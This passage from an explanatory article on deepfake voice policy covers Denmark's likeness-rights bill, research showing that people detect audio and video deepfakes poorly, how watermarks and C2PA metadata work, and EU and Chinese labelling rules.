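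Denmark's bill would exempt parody and political or social criticism, unless the imitation amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, accepted that the line would be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. She said in B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) that someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak.

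Under the draft, protection would last for 50 years after a person's death (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). This would have covered many of the dead public figures whose likenesses Sora's users exploited. The draft would also make unauthorised imitations illegal content, which people could report to platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. But the timetable has slipped. Danish parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, and in June 2026 the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) still expected it to take effect on 1 July. Stampe introduced the bill on 8 October and hoped it would take effect at the new year.

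Rights like these help a singer, or a woman whose ex-boyfriend posts a fake video of her, because there is something to take down and often someone to sue. They add little against a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice, because fraud is already illegal and the family learns of the imitation only after the call has ended and the money is gone.

### Can people learn to recognise fakes?

OpenAI's third request seems the easiest to satisfy, but teaching people about deepfakes is different from teaching them to detect one. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai, Bray and colleagues played recordings in English and Mandarin to 529 people. Listeners detected 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved their performance only slightly. The fake voices predated the latest products. More recent research found that a short course changed listeners'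 brain responses but did not change their accuracy.

Results for video are similar. In *Fooled twice* (2021), Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra asked 210 people to identify deepfake videos. Participants were right about 58% of the time, little better than guessing, and overestimated their own ability. Neither telling them why detection mattered nor paying them for correct answers made them more accurate, so a poster campaign asking people to watch carefully probably wouldn't help.

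Warnings about deepfakes can even do harm. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found that warnings did not help people tell real political videos from fake ones, but made them more likely to disbelieve real ones.

Suppose a listener judges 100 fake and 100 real recordings, and correctly identifies 60 of the fakes and 70 of the real ones, for 130 right answers. After a warning, the listener becomes more suspicious and correctly identifies 70 fakes and 60 real recordings, which is still 130. A campaign that measured only the fakes would report an improvement of ten percentage points, even though the listener now also calls ten more real recordings fake. Trials of public education therefore need to include genuine recordings.

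Teaching people what to do is more promising, because it doesn't require them to hear that a voice is fake. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who got a call from what sounded like an acquaintance, Ajoy, saying that a relative was in hospital. He transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour. Contacting the real Ajoy was the right check, but he did it only after he had paid, and found that Ajoy had never called.

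Seth recommends ending such a call and ringing the person back on a saved number. This works equally well however good the voice clone is, and it doesn't require people to distrust every recording they hear. But it is hard to get people to do it when someone they love seems to be in danger. A useful trial would stage a suspicious call, with participants' prior consent, and count how many people ring back, which a quiz about audio clips can't measure.

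### How do watermarks and metadata work?

If people can't hear the difference, software may still find a watermark or a signed record that the developer added.

To add a simple audio watermark, the developer uses a secret key to produce a long, random-looking sequence of pluses and minuses, and adds it very quietly to the numbers that represent the sound. To check a recording, the detector multiplies each number by the matching plus or minus and adds up the results. The watermark's contributions are all positive, so over *n* numbers their total grows in proportion to *n*. The speech's contributions mostly cancel out, so their total typically grows only with √*n*. The watermark therefore stands out about twice as clearly in a clip four times as long.

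SynthID, Google's watermark, uses neural networks to hide and find its pattern but has similar problems. Someone can weaken a watermark by adding noise, compressing the file, re-recording it through a loudspeaker or running it through another speech model. A very short clip may contain too little of the pattern. Usually only the developer or its partners can run the detector. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off a watermark that separate software adds to the output.

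Signed metadata, such as the C2PA record on Sora's videos, is a separate statement about the file. The software calculates a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if the content changes. It puts the hash in a record with facts such as which tool made the video, and signs the record with the developer's private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the content has changed. The signed record is extremely hard to forge, but it is very easily lost because a screen recording doesn't copy it and many platforms discard it when they process an upload.

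In both cases, a mark is good evidence that a developer's tool produced or altered something, but the absence of one is almost no evidence that the material is authentic. Marks can also mislead. A politician caught in a genuine recording could run it through an AI editor, which might add a mark, and then present the marked copy as proof that the entire recording was fake.

### Do the marks reach viewers?

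In 2026, OpenAI made real progress on its own fourth request. On 31 July it added SynthID to supported audio from GPT-Live, both in ChatGPT and through the API, and its public verification tool began detecting OpenAI's signals in audio files. OpenAI also let developers build the check into their own products. A newsroom can now test a suspicious recording without asking the company for help. The tool doesn't help someone in the middle of a phone call, who has no file to upload and no reason yet to suspect the voice is AI-generated.

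Governments have made marking, once voluntary, a legal requirement. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it. People or companies that publish a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for evidently artistic or satirical work. In May, EU negotiators agreed that developers of systems already on the market would have until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

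China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and require more of platforms. Services that generate media must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a spoken notice in an audio clip, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. If the uploader declares that a file is AI-made, or the platform detects signs that it is, the platform must warn users that it may be synthetic. India also strengthened its labelling and traceability requirements in 2026, according to Seth.

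Social platforms often failed to label AI-generated content in 2025. That October, the Washington Post uploaded a fake Sora video with C2PA metadata to eight social networks. Only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial, and it put the notice in the video's description, where many people would miss it. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts in its audit. Both tests came before the European duties took effect, so they show how badly the voluntary arrangement worked but don't show how platforms behave now.

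Labelling rules also miss the case OpenAI listed first. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, criticises the AI Act's rollout for leaving out identity verification. Someone using a synthetic voice to get into a bank account will not declare it. They will use a tool that adds no mark, or damage the mark before calling, so the bank still needs a check that works when the caller is lying.

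### Did advance notice make the difference?

Several changes began before the Voice Engine preview, so it could not have been their original cause. Bank supervisors asked for layered checks in 2021, and the first NO FAKES proposals date from 2023. Tennessee passed its law and the FCC ruled on AI voices in robocalls before the preview was announced. The FCC ruling followed the fake Biden call that GZERO Media mentioned in its coverage of the preview.

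Public tools and scandals explain much of the rest. Cogent Strategies opens its discussion of the NO FAKES Act with a fake song by Drake and The Weeknd and fake images of Taylor Swift, all of which appeared before March 2024. Danish politicians were also responding to what people could already do. The notes to a 2025 draft of the Danish bill, on the Danish parliament's website, mention easy-to-use tools already online, including phone apps. None of this reasoning depends on a model that the public couldn't use.

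Private influence is harder to rule out. Some of the policymakers who saw OpenAI's private demonstrations may have acted on them without saying so. The evidence can't show whether a bank that added a one-time password in 2025 was responding to OpenAI, its supervisor, a salesman from Pindrop or a fraud it never disclosed.

Altman's 2025 speech is more likely to have influenced the discussion, since American Banker cited it when reporting that banks were rethinking biometrics. But he could have given the same speech even if OpenAI had never built Voice Engine or had sold it to everyone. Limiting access is only one way to draw the right people's attention to a warning.

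Of the four steps, tracing the origin of content advanced furthest, followed by legal protection against sexual images. General rights over a voice came more slowly, and banks mostly reduced their reliance on voice checks without phasing them out. Public education advanced least. The two steps that advanced most involved legal duties with deadlines, such as 48 hours for a platform or 2 August for a developer. OpenAI's request to the banks had no legal force or deadline, and OpenAI had no power to impose either.

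OpenAI controlled its own products, but it opened GPT-Live to the public 23 days before adding SynthID watermarks, even though it had watermarked Voice Engine's audio in 2024.
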